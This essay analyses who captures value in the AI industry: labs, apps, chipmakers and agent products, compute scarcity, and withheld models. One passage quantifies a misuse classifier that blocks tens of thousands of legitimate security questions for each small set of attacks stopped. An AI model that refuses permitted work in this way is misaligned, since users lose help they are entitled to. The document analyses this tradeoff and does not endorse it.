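Evans's argument also counts against some companies that hold agenda-setting positions. He compares the chatbot to the web browser, since both are little more than an input box and an output box. Microsoft won the browser market in the 1990s, but other companies built the services that mattered. In February ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, yet 80 per cent of its users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in all of 2025, or under three a day. Evans expects the value to go to products built for particular jobs,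 perhaps by hundreds of new companies that choose their models freely. A general assistant may not be one of those products, even if it has an enormous audience.

*Three theses on AI value capture* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo, May 2026) describes the labs as squeezed between customers who can leave at once and suppliers who each have a monopoly. For a company that calls a model through an API, they write, "switching providers is a configuration change", and the company keeps the data it would need to adapt another model. Open-weight models limit what the labs can charge. The essay lists MiniMax M2.5, the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 at $25.

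These two prices only partly support the argument. There is a ceiling on price, but some customers were paying about 22 times as much for the frontier model, so they did not regard the two models as equal. For their tasks, the market looked more like B or D, with one better supplier, than like A. Such a supplier can charge up to the price of the weaker model plus whatever the better answer is worth to the customer, which can be a lot.

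Garicano and Saa-Requejo consider whether a lab could stay ahead without network effects by improving its model through use, as Google did with search. Google's better results attracted more searches, which improved the results further, and Microsoft could not match this. They doubt that most labs can do the same, because the data that would improve a model at work sits on customers' servers and contracts usually forbid labs to train on it, though they allow that coding may be an exception. They also use EMI, but to make a different point from Teece's. They say EMI had to spend all its scanner revenue on staying ahead, and they expect the labs to put every dollar into the next training run for the same reason.

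The essay's other main claim is that "intelligence is not the bottleneck" in most organisations. A tax authority that wants AI to flag suspected fraud, for example, can use existing models to compare declarations and find anomalies. But it has to justify each adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model barely speeds this up. The essay's historical parallel is the $27 billion that the United States began spending on digital hospital records in 2009. The money bought the technology, but the work was not reorganised around it, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day completing records and about a quarter with patients.

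The argument for the "implementation layer" differs here from the argument for the app, because the scarce ability in the tax example belongs to the customer, the tax authority. A software firm can charge for that ability only if it knows how to redesign the authority's procedures better than the authority and competing consultants do. Otherwise the customer keeps most of the gain, as in market C.

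Garicano and Saa-Requejo do not take competition between models for granted either. They want a coalition of middle-sized powers to fund an open-weight model one or two steps behind the frontier. They think it would protect those countries if access to frontier models were rationed or a single provider tried to lock in the market.

Kshirsagar and Chen (2025), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, put more weight on switching costs. They argued that alliances of cloud companies and labs were pricing low while companies chose their AI suppliers, and would keep these customers later because of integration work, staff training and multi-year contracts. They also assumed that model capabilities were reaching a plateau, which turned out to be wrong, but the case for holding the customer doesn't depend on a plateau. If both labs in market A improve until their answers are worth 30 cents, at the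 same cost of 2, the app's share rises from 8 cents to 28. The app benefits even from large improvements, as long as the labs improve together.

Kshirsagar and Chen also argue that the low prices depend on accounting, because companies write off AI chips over five or six years although the chips remain useful for only one to three. This part of their argument is weaker. Garicano and Saa-Requejo reported in May that rental prices were rising even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which suggests that old chips keep more value than Kshirsagar and Chen supposed, at least while chips are scarce.

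### What happened to earlier infrastructure

Narayanan and Kapur compare AI with six other industries that needed enormous investment: railways, electricity, telecommunications, aviation, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the firms that built the capacity earned thin margins or went bankrupt, and most of the gains went to businesses that used it. American railways earned an estimated 15 per cent a year up to 1860, counting indirect returns, while demand exceeded capacity. Many failed once capacity caught up. In the late 1990s, according to Narayanan and Kapur, telecommunications capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and stocks lost roughly $2 trillion in value.

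The exceptions are cloud computing, where customers face switching costs, and chip manufacturing, where TSMC has a near-monopoly. Infrastructure can evidently be very profitable under either condition, and Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to aim for switching costs.

Evans considers mobile data a better comparison than fibre, because a mobile operator has to buy more equipment as traffic grows, much as a lab has to buy more computing. Mobile traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years. The industry takes in about a trillion dollars a year, yet its share prices have stayed flat, and the companies whose apps run on the networks captured the value. He points out that even TSMC earned only $53 billion last year, less than half of what Apple alone earned. The comparison with Apple is a fair measure of how the industry's income divides, but it is less convincing as a warning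 to the labs, since a secure $53 billion a year would satisfy most investors.

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology-policy clinic at Princeton, explains the thin margins differently in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. He finds that the owners of railway, electricity and telecommunications infrastructure faced three constraints, which he attributes largely to regulation. Railways and utilities had to charge regulated rates and could not take a share of what a harvest or a factory earned. They could not see which of their customers' activities were most profitable. They also faced high barriers to entering their customers' businesses, partly because regulators stopped them.

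He thinks none of the three applies to AI companies. No regulator caps the price of tokens, cloud companies can see from usage which applications succeed, and Microsoft and Google already sell applications of their own. If regulation was what held earlier owners back, the histories give little reason to expect thin margins in AI.

The record does not clearly favour either side. Kshirsagar traces the limits on railways to a law of 1887 and says they took effect only nearly two decades later, but many railways had gone bankrupt before then. Aviation, which he leaves out, also fits his argument poorly, because the United States stopped regulating domestic air fares after 1978 and airlines still earned little. Cloud computing supports his argument, because it has had no price regulator and has good margins. Comparing six industries with different technologies, laws and periods is not enough to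 separate the effect of regulation from that of competition, and Narayanan and Kapur turn to Bertrand's theory partly because others dispute what the history shows.

The theory suggests that Kshirsagar's first point matters less than his other two. With two equal labs and enough computing capacity, the price is 2 cents whether or not a regulator caps it. But a supplier that can watch an app succeed and then launch its own version threatens the app even if tokens are cheap, because it can turn market A into market C.

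### Judgment and the supply of good questions

If answers become cheap, choosing the question and deciding what to do with the answer could become the scarce part of the work. The University of Toronto economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) make a version of this argument in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. They divide a decision into prediction, which gives the probability of each outcome, and judgment, which gives each outcome a value. AI might predict that a packaging supplier will deliver late one time in ten, but somebody at the manufacturer has to decide how much a late delivery matters. They write that as prediction improves, the distribution of judgment will increasingly determine the distribution of wealth and power.

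The evidence for this is weaker than the article suggests. It relies partly on a study of scientists by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The article's other study, by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that AI raised the productivity of call-centre staff by 14 per cent on average and that of novices by 34 per cent. The Toronto economists attribute this to the fact that the job depends mainly on predicting the best reply. The study therefore concerns work where judgment is not scarce, so the prediction about work where it is scarce still lacks support.

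*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models which questions should go to geniuses rather than routine workers. It places questions on a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. Routine workers can only extrapolate from that answer, so the value of their answers falls steadily with distance from it and reaches zero at a distance *q*, beyond which they do better not to answer. A genius can work out any answer afresh, but the net value of doing so falls with the square of the distance. At distance *d*, a routine answer is worth 1 − *d*/*q* and a genius's answer is worth 1 − *ηd*², where *η* measures how hard new knowledge is to create.

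With *q* = 0.25 and *η* = 2, a routine answer at a distance of 0.1 from the known answer is worth 0.60 and a genius's is worth 0.98, so sending the question to the genius adds 0.38. At 0.25, the routine answer is worth nothing, so the genius adds the full 0.875 her answer is worth. At 0.5, the far end of the line, her answer is worth only 0.5. A manager with one genius should therefore send her the questions at the edge of what routine workers can handle, rather than the easy or the most remote ones. If new knowledge is costly enough to create, the best questions for her are somewhat closer to the known answer than that edge.

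The paper then adds an unlimited supply of AI geniuses that are somewhat less efficient than human ones. At first, AI takes over some questions from the human geniuses, who move to the most remote questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Once the manager reorganises all the work, AI also replaces the routine workers, unless its costs rise very steeply with distance.

A router that chooses between cheap and expensive models does a job like this manager's, and doing it well can be valuable. Assigning a single genius to the right question gains more than twice as much as assigning it to the easy one. But the manager in the economic model maximises the total value of the answers and earns nothing herself. Whether a router's owner earns anything depends on whether other routers can do the job as well. The router also contributes less if the best model becomes plentiful and cheap enough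 to take every question.

In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on *Genius on Demand*, Luis Garicano (2025), who later wrote the essay with Saa-Requejo, adds prices and asks what is scarce once AI is widespread. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 60 per cent of those it attempts. If there are more problems than computing to attempt them, the owner of the computing earns 0.6 per problem and the owner of a problem earns nothing for owning it. If computing is plentiful and AI can work without people, some computing sits idle, so its price falls to zero and the owner of the problem gets the 0.6. If every task still needs a person, the income goes to labour. Garicano's example is radiology, where liability and the variety of real cases keep a human in charge and radiologists' wages have reached record levels.

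The second situation is the best theoretical case for controlling the questions, but it may not last. Garicano assumes that entrepreneurs can create new problems by paying to package a messy need into a task that AI can attempt: specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. If packaging costs 0.2, entrepreneurs create new tasks until computing is scarce again. A task then sells for 0.2, just enough to cover the packaging, and computing earns the other 0.4. Owners of problems keep the full 0.6 only if packaging a new one costs at least that much.

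A company such as Microsoft or SAP does much of this packaging when it connects records, permissions and checks to a model. It can charge for the work if others cannot do it as cheaply. But as it makes the packaging easier, people will hand more tasks to AI and need more of the computing that other firms control. Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote in May that chip production was the immediate constraint on the AI economy. While that remains true, in Garicano's model, the income goes to the owners of computing.

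## The case for frontier models and the computing behind them

A firm that controls access to customers has a weak position if only one supplier can give a good answer. In the 10-cent example, a lab with a lead over the next-best model kept 6 of the 8 cents, even though a single app controlled access to users. People who expect power to stay with frontier models think that such leads will last or grow, and that a shortage of computing protects them.

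### What buyers pay for a lead

In *The moat is moot*, Nicolas (2026) concedes most of what critics say about individual models. A given level of capability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and open-weight models now supply most of the paid tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. Yet in October 2026 buyers there spent 72 per cent of their money on closed models, whose makers do not release the trained parameters. A token from a closed model cost 4.3 times as much as one from an open-weight model in January and 6.2 times as much in October.

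Nicolas attributes the premium to the pace of releases. Open-weight models take about four months to match a frontier model, but OpenAI and Anthropic release new models at a median interval of eight weeks. By the time open-weight models catch up with a frontier model, buyers are paying the premium for its successor.

The ratio makes the labs' position look better than it is. Both prices on OpenRouter fell, and in nine months the premium shrank from 93 cents per million tokens to about 44. The difference matters more here than the ratio, because the lab's 6 cents in the earlier example were the difference between the values of two answers. The averages also mix easy tasks with hard ones, so they don't measure what anyone would pay for a better answer to the same question. Still, a buyer who thought the models interchangeable would have no reason to pay a premium.

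### Whether a lead can feed on itself

Labs now use their own models for AI research, which might turn a small lead into a large one. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a more capable model does more research, adding to the lab's total research effort and producing a still more capable model. Davidson thinks the latest evidence moderately favours the view that this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when the amount of computing stays fixed.

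Much of that evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which studied research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and cautiously attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing the research. Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster.

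In November, OpenAI published more dramatic figures on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives this token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

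*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Because the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the slower pace means a model gives the right token about 2 per cent more probability than a model from the year before, and the faster pace about 17 per cent more.

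This does not mean that models are improving seven times as fast. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also includes Anthropic's own loss curve, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The omission is large, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Models therefore made much more progress before 2026 than the nearly flat line suggests, and the steep line since then may exaggerate their progress. In a note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR acknowledges that two capability indices show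 no break like the one in the loss. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens.

The measurement has problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small, as OpenAI admits, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. The change came too early to cause a break in 2026, but if the new tokens were longer and so harder to predict, it would have made the earlier line too flat and the ratio of 7.1 too high.

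Even if the break is real, AI research may not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to enlarge its pretraining runs and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Clearing such a backlog can speed up progress only once. Pachocki, by contrast, thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. The loss figures so far are consistent with both explanations.

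Faster progress would make each month of a lead worth more, but it would not by itself lengthen the lead. If a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, four months later, it stays four months behind however fast both go. Nicolas cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the four months between the best closed and open-weight models amounted to about 8 points on its capability index. At twice the speed, the same four months would amount to about 16 points, and a customer might pay much more to avoid waiting. To lengthen the lead in months, the leader would need an advantage that the follower doesn't get later, such as more computing or a method that stays secret.

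Narayanan and Kapur doubt that any lab will pull away for good, mainly because secrets have not lasted long so far. At least three companies have stayed at the frontier, and they adopted the main advances, including larger models, more computing per answer and reinforcement learning, at almost the same time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist describes a case with a longer gap. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its progress on Epoch AI's index became about twice as fast, and it led the field for a while. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, but Anthropic then caught up and took the lead, so having a valuable method well before a main rival did not secure OpenAI's position. On this reading, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic may be the same improvement a year later.

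Narayanan and Kapur call a permanent breakaway "highly implausible". They add that it would be unprecedented and that many investors and policymakers do not want to bet on it. The lack of precedent is weaker evidence here than usual, since few earlier technologies could do the research that improved them. Investors' reluctance is a good reason to plan for other outcomes, but it is not evidence of how likely a breakaway is. The history of lost leads is better evidence, though most of it dates from before AI did much of the labs' research.

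### Who chooses the questions for an unreleased model

A lab does not have to sell access to its best model. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by a model it had not released, that solved or made progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

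Mathematicians have many more open problems than that, and nobody outside OpenAI could give the model another one without the company's consent. Even if every problem came from lists that mathematicians had drawn up for their own use, OpenAI controlled which ones the model attempted and when the results were released, and it did not need an app, a default or a router to do so.

The release also made work for mathematicians who had not asked for it. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. The other 400 or so did not, and mathematicians who check them have less time for their own questions.

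Under the setter model, however, OpenAI had little power to make mathematicians worse off. Their reversion point was to carry on as before, and a problem that OpenAI left out was no harder than it had been in September. The company could favour some questions over others, but that power becomes coercive only when people cannot manage without the answer, or when a competitor who has it leaves them behind.

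Anthropic has held models back for a different reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing frontier development and lists steps that Anthropic, the company he leads, has already taken. News reports did not clearly separate a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model from a pause in releasing models that already exist. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes the training delay as a measure to improve security and alignment, not a response to any incident. On the release pause, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic "paused the general release of new frontier models" until its misuse classifiers improve. Anthropic also restricted its employees' use of one frontier model while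 it tested the model further.

A misuse classifier is a program that looks for dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack, so that the developer can block them. It lets the developer influence how people use models already on sale, but many of the questions it blocks are harmless. Suppose a model gets a million questions a day about computer security, 1,000 of them from attackers. A classifier that blocks 95 per cent of the attackers' questions and 2 per cent of the rest would stop 950 questions from attackers and 19,980 from legitimate users. Making it more lenient would let more attackers through. The developer chooses the balance, and the app's maker has to accept it or use another model.

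Usage rules are a blunter form of control, because they can put a whole subject or kind of research off limits. The supplier therefore partly sets the agenda of a company that depends on one model. But a refusal constrains the customer only if the next-best model is much worse or its developer also refuses. If a legitimate security firm can take its question to another lab, the first lab loses a sale and has little influence on what the firm does.

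Withholding a model costs its owner sales too. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to act on its mission. Investors did not seem to mind this time. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may have taken the pause as a sign of how capable the models are, but a one-day rise in the share price could have other causes.

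Governments may take some of these decisions away from the labs. Amodei wants legislation that could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved accordingly, and he suggests that a federal centre might decide when a pause is needed. Officials can also just ask the labs, as the US National Security Agency did over cryptography research, according to The New York Times. Such a request is practical because only a few companies have models this capable, and it would be much harder to enforce against hundreds of apps running open-weight models.

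### Too few chips

The owners of computing have an advantage that does not depend on any one model. The most advanced AI chips need TSMC's N3 manufacturing process. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who expect the labs to make little profit, cite figures on its use from the research firm SemiAnalysis. AI chips took 9 per cent of N3 output in 2025, and in March 2026 SemiAnalysis projected that they would take 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. AI has so far been able to grow by taking capacity from other products, but at 90 per cent little would be left to take. Taking all of it would raise AI's supply by only a ninth, and further growth would have to come from new factories or better chips.

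Newcomers cannot quickly match the multi-year contracts that Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have with TSMC and memory-chip makers. TSMC and Nvidia ration their products, though they could raise prices until demand fell to meet supply. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that both companies do this because they want the market to grow so that they can earn more from it later.

This policy also benefits the customers at the front of the queue. In a hypothetical case where a chip is worth $50,000 to the last buyer who could get one, a cloud company with a contract to buy it for $30,000 gains $20,000 from its place in the queue. Whoever holds the contract keeps this gap between the contract price and the market value, so Garicano and Saa-Requejo are only partly right that the gains from scarcity go to TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers. Their claim holds for the high profits these firms already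 earn.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May how much AI the world's chips could serve. It assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing, ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. The result depends heavily on how much input comes with each request. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 tokens of output, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, and 500 million with 128,000.

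Long inputs are expensive for two reasons. The model first has to process the whole input, which takes computing that grows faster than the length of the text. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the stored results for everything that came before. In Epoch AI's setting, making the input 16 times longer reduces the output of the same chips by a factor of 40. This matters to firms in agenda-setting positions because much of what they do is supply context. An office assistant that attaches a long purchasing history to the manager's question becomes harder to replace, but also more dependent on whoever owns the chips.

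Epoch AI estimated demand by extending the heavy use of AI at Meta and Apple to all software engineers who use AI every day, which gave between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. It estimated that demand grows roughly tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply rises by a factor of about 2.9 a year. With medium-length inputs, the chips could serve 6 billion tokens a second. From that starting point, the high estimate of demand would overtake supply in less than five months and the low estimate in a little over three years. With the longest inputs, the high estimate was already eight times what the chips could serve.

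Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. Most programmers probably use fewer tokens than those at Meta, and the calculation leaves out efficiency gains, which let smaller models do work that once needed large ones. Epoch AI still concluded that a shortage was likely near, particularly for agents that work with long contexts.

### Whose requests get served

When computing is short, somebody has to decide which requests go unanswered. Suppose a lab has capacity for 40 requests. Fifty programmers would each pay 50 cents for an answer, and 50 students would each pay 5 cents. If the lab sells to the highest bidders, it answers 40 programmers and no students, and the answers are worth $20. If it splits the capacity equally between the groups, it answers 20 of each, and the answers are worth only $11, but the students may stay as customers. The lab can also keep some capacity for its own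 research, but then fewer people get an answer under either rule.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has used quotas, reducing users' allowances at peak hours and encouraging them to work at other times. It also expects prices for large models to rise, so that the most productive uses, such as programming, get the best models and everyday users move to smaller ones. An app with loyal student users can't prevent this. It can pay more on their behalf or send their questions to a weaker model. The weaker model will be good enough for many questions, and Epoch AI expects the cheap models of the near future to match today's frontier models.

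SemiAnalysis concludes that, because computing is scarce, the labs can sustain high gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers). This is the capacity exception to Bertrand's model, so the argument holds even if all models are equally good. Current margins are far from zero. Evans wrote in July that reports put them at 40 to 50 per cent for inference, and Nicolas cites readings of Anthropic's prospectus that range from 65 to 85 per cent, depending on how analysts treat payments to cloud partners and the computing for free users. Evans's figure excludes the cost of training the next model, which he says is far larger than revenue.

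Scarcity helps a lab's margin only if the lab got its computing for less than the current price. A lab that rents chips at today's rates passes the gain on to the chips' owner. SemiAnalysis's argument therefore works best for labs that signed long contracts early. Unless a lab owns its chips, the argument holds only until those contracts expire.

Narayanan and Kapur think that investment and better algorithms will end the computing shortage. Evans agrees that the present situation cannot last, but is less sure what will replace it. Spending of a trillion dollars or more on data centres is coming, and a new method could cut the computing needed for inference by 90 per cent next month, or double demand. He attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to software development alone. If a consumer product with hundreds of millions of daily users needed as much computing, he writes, today's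 infrastructure could not support it at any price.

The cost of training could protect the leading labs even after chips become plentiful. Evans recalls Rock's Law, under which the cost of a leading chip factory doubles every four years. As costs rose, the number of companies at the frontier of chipmaking fell from dozens to one. Frontier training costs have grown much faster. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate that these costs have multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, or by 33 every four years. This growth has not left AI with very few competitors, because investment has risen as well. Two companies that had fallen behind, Meta and Musk's xAI, could afford to return to the leaderboards this year.

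Evans's main reply is that TSMC, the survivor of that contest, does not capture a large share of the value that others build on its chips, as his comparison with Apple showed. This reply is weaker than it seems for two reasons. If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right that TSMC holds its prices down on purpose, its profit understates what it could earn. And once TSMC has shipped a chip, it cannot control what people ask the models that run on it, whereas a lab that serves a model from its own data centres receives every request and can refuse any of them. TSMC's position is thus better evidence about a lab's likely share of profits than about the lab's control over questions.

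### When the best model is not for sale

A company can easily control the questions without owning a model while several good models are on the market. The purchasing manager's software company can send her question about packaging to any of them, and she would gain little from a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. If only an unreleased model could answer her, the company's router would have nowhere to send the question, and the company would earn nothing from that request even though it had her attention. The model's owner would then decide both what to ask and who receives the answer.

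How long this control lasts depends on the model's lead over its rivals. If an open-weight model catches up in about four months, as Nicolas reports, the owner controls a given class of questions for roughly that long. Delays such as Anthropic's shorten the period because rivals keep working. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed shared limits on frontier development, which would also give followers time to catch up unless the limits applied to them too.

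A model's owner also needs to know what to ask. OpenAI could put 4,000 open problems in mathematics to its model without any customers, because the problems are public and a computer can check the answers to many of them. It could not have done the same with 4,000 purchasing decisions, because those questions arise inside companies and the model would need prices and delivery records held in systems such as SAP's. A lab that keeps its best model to itself can work through the public questions, but to reach the private ones it has to sell the model or persuade companies to give it access to their records.

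## The case that the same firms will hold both the models and the customers

In the 10-cent example, one company owned the model, another owned the app, and the two bargained over the profit. Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to avoid this bargaining by owning the app as well. They largely agree with Garicano and Saa-Requejo that selling access to models will earn little in the long run. But they object to treating the labs as only model vendors, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo do, and call this "an increasingly outdated notion".

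### From tokens to digital workers

Narayanan and Kapur sort what a lab can sell into layers. The bottom layer is access to a model, which customers can easily replace. The next layer is products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, followed by business software that applies AI to a firm's own records. The top layer is "digital workers", agents that do an employee's job. Labs, often together with consulting firms, also send engineers to help customers reorganise their work.

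Digital workers offer AI companies the most revenue, because a customer would pay for them out of its wage bill, which is far bigger than its software budget. Narayanan and Kapur expect customers to resist digital workers the most for the same reason. They say Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such product from a major AI company. OpenAI followed in September with agents called dots. According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working while its user is away. If a competitor launches a product in the evening, the user can phone the dot and have a revised marketing plan by morning.

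The labs have also been releasing products in the layer below. OpenAI sells ChatGPT for Financial Services, which combines financial data with AI for research and client work. In November, Anthropic launched office software to compete with Microsoft's. That month it also introduced Claude Ship, which reviews and fixes programmers' code changes and approves those that a team's policy allows.

By spring, OpenAI had moved further than Anthropic into selling its own products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) put ChatGPT at about 66 per cent of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic still earned about 80 per cent of its revenue from companies and developers, many of them buying model access. Claude Code's annual revenue rate was $2.5 billion in February, about a twelfth of the $30 billion rate that Anthropic as a whole reached in March.

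Moving up has worked for some companies but not others. Narayanan and Kapur recall that IBM turned to services when computer hardware became a commodity, while telecommunications companies tried for years to sell more than connections and failed. The labs hope to join the makers of business software, who have kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades. Those companies have customers who find it hard to leave, and they can copy their software for nothing. A lab can hope to acquire such customers, but it will still have to pay for the computing behind every answer, so its margins may remain lower even if nobody leaves.

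### What would hold a customer

Narayanan and Kapur's first mechanism is embedding. An AI system that a company uses every day accumulates conversations, indexed documents, custom instructions and tests of what counts as a good answer. The company can still replace the model, but would lose much of what has built up around it.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes an agent that joins a team's channels in Slack, a workplace chat program. Everyone in a channel works with the same Claude, which remembers relevant information from the discussion and, with permission, draws on other channels and data sources. In its "ambient" mode, it can bring up matters that nobody asked about, such as a task with no recent activity. According to Todorova's *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (2026), it uses its memory and standing instructions to decide when to join a conversation. Claude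 Tag can therefore put a question before a team without anybody typing it, which puts Anthropic in a position to set the team's agenda.

After a year in a manufacturer's purchasing department, an AI agent might hold the only written account of why the company dropped a supplier. Narayanan and Kapur warn that a company effectively cannot fire a digital worker that lacks built-in portability. Anthropic lets administrators confine memories to particular channels, cap spending and read a log of everything the agent has done, but its announcement does not mention a way to move those memories to a competitor's agent.

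Narayanan and Kapur admit that much of the data that would bind a customer is held in other companies' systems, such as SAP's and Salesforce's. A lab could try to control the agents that connect these systems, but if open standards make those agents easy to replace, the customers or independent integrators will keep the value. Claude Tag has a further weakness because Anthropic reaches Slack conversations through Salesforce, which owns Slack and sells its own agents.

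The second mechanism is an ecosystem like the one around Windows, but it has been weak so far. Narayanan and Kapur judge OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT unsuccessful and Claude's plugins too limited to keep customers from leaving. Training on customers' data could have a stronger effect, because each customer would improve the product for the others. Most companies have been reluctant to allow this, but Narayanan and Kapur point out that one customer per industry could start the process if the incentive were good enough. If one manufacturer gave a lab its purchasing records in return for a discount, competing manufacturers might then choose that lab for its improved product.

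A lab can also bind customers by contract, with multi-year agreements, prepaid credits or discounts for committed spending. Narayanan and Kapur doubt this will last, since experienced purchasers will insist on portability before they sign. They think bundling is more powerful. Microsoft and Google can put an assistant into office software that a company already pays for, so the AI seems to cost nothing extra, and discuss it when the company renews the software. Bundling works against OpenAI and Anthropic, which often rent computing from the companies that outsell them.

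Customers may stay with a product out of habit even when no contract binds them. Employees who rely on an agent can lose the skill of working without one while they get better at directing that product. Some people also grow fond of a model's manner, and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back. Narayanan and Kapur add a more speculative case, in which buyers cannot tell how good the work was even afterwards. People choose lawyers and consultants largely by reputation for this reason, and they may choose AI for writing or strategic advice in the same way. The claim that buyers can see on hundreds of benchmarks that the leading models are alike may still hold for other work, since benchmarks are most informative about tasks with answers that somebody can check.

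Outcome pricing, the last item on the list, is a way to collect money from customers who are already locked in, but it does not lock them in itself. Suppose an agent uses $200 of computing to resolve 1,000 support tickets and saves the customer $5,000. A lab that charges 20 per cent of the saving gets $1,000, but only if no competitor offers the same result for $900. Narayanan and Kapur do not expect much outcome pricing soon, because labs know too little about their customers' operations to measure results. If a lab charged per ticket, customers could put several problems into one ticket, and the lab could close tickets without solving anything.

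A lab can also keep a customer without making a profit on it, which weakens the argument more than Narayanan and Kapur allow. If two equally good labs know that a captive customer will later bring $100,000 in extra profit, each will offer discounts of up to that amount to sign the customer first. The labs then compete on price before the lock-in instead of after it. The introductory credit that Anthropic gave eligible organisations with Claude Tag may be a small example. A lab makes extra profit overall only if it has a better offer when customers choose, or if customers later turn out to be worth more than its rivals expected. Lock-in still harms customers who did not expect it and so never asked for the discount.

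### Selling a rival's model

In September 2026 OpenAI began letting business customers use other developers' models inside its product. IT之家's *中国大模型首次进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系，Kimi K3接入Codex企业通道* (2026) reports that Baseten, an American company that runs open-weight models, joined OpenAI's marketplace for businesses. Customers can choose the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness. According to 环球网's *中国开源模型首次进入OpenAI企业客户采购体系* (2026), the cost counts towards what they have already committed to spend with OpenAI, so they need not approve a new supplier. Tibo Sottiaux, a leading developer of Codex at OpenAI, said he was proud of the arrangement (新浪财经, 2026).

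Elon Musk has promised something similar for Grok, his company's assistant. In *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026), the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz cites a post by Musk saying that Grok's agent would use the best model for a task even if another company made it.

Tunguz gives several reasons for a lab to do this. It can collect a commission without paying for the computing, and customers who find every model in one place have less reason to leave. The lab also learns which models suit which tasks, and can use that to route requests and train its own models. OpenAI may learn less, because Baseten promises not to keep prompts, although Codex could still record which model a customer chose.

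Whether a lab should offer a rival's model depends on how likely its customers are to leave. Suppose a company spends $100 on hard programming tasks and $100 on easy ones, and OpenAI makes $40 of profit on each. Kimi could do the easy tasks for $20. If OpenAI offers Kimi for those tasks and takes a 10 per cent commission, its profit falls from $80 to $42. That is still worthwhile if there is more than about a 48 per cent chance that the company would otherwise take all its work to a harness that offers Kimi.

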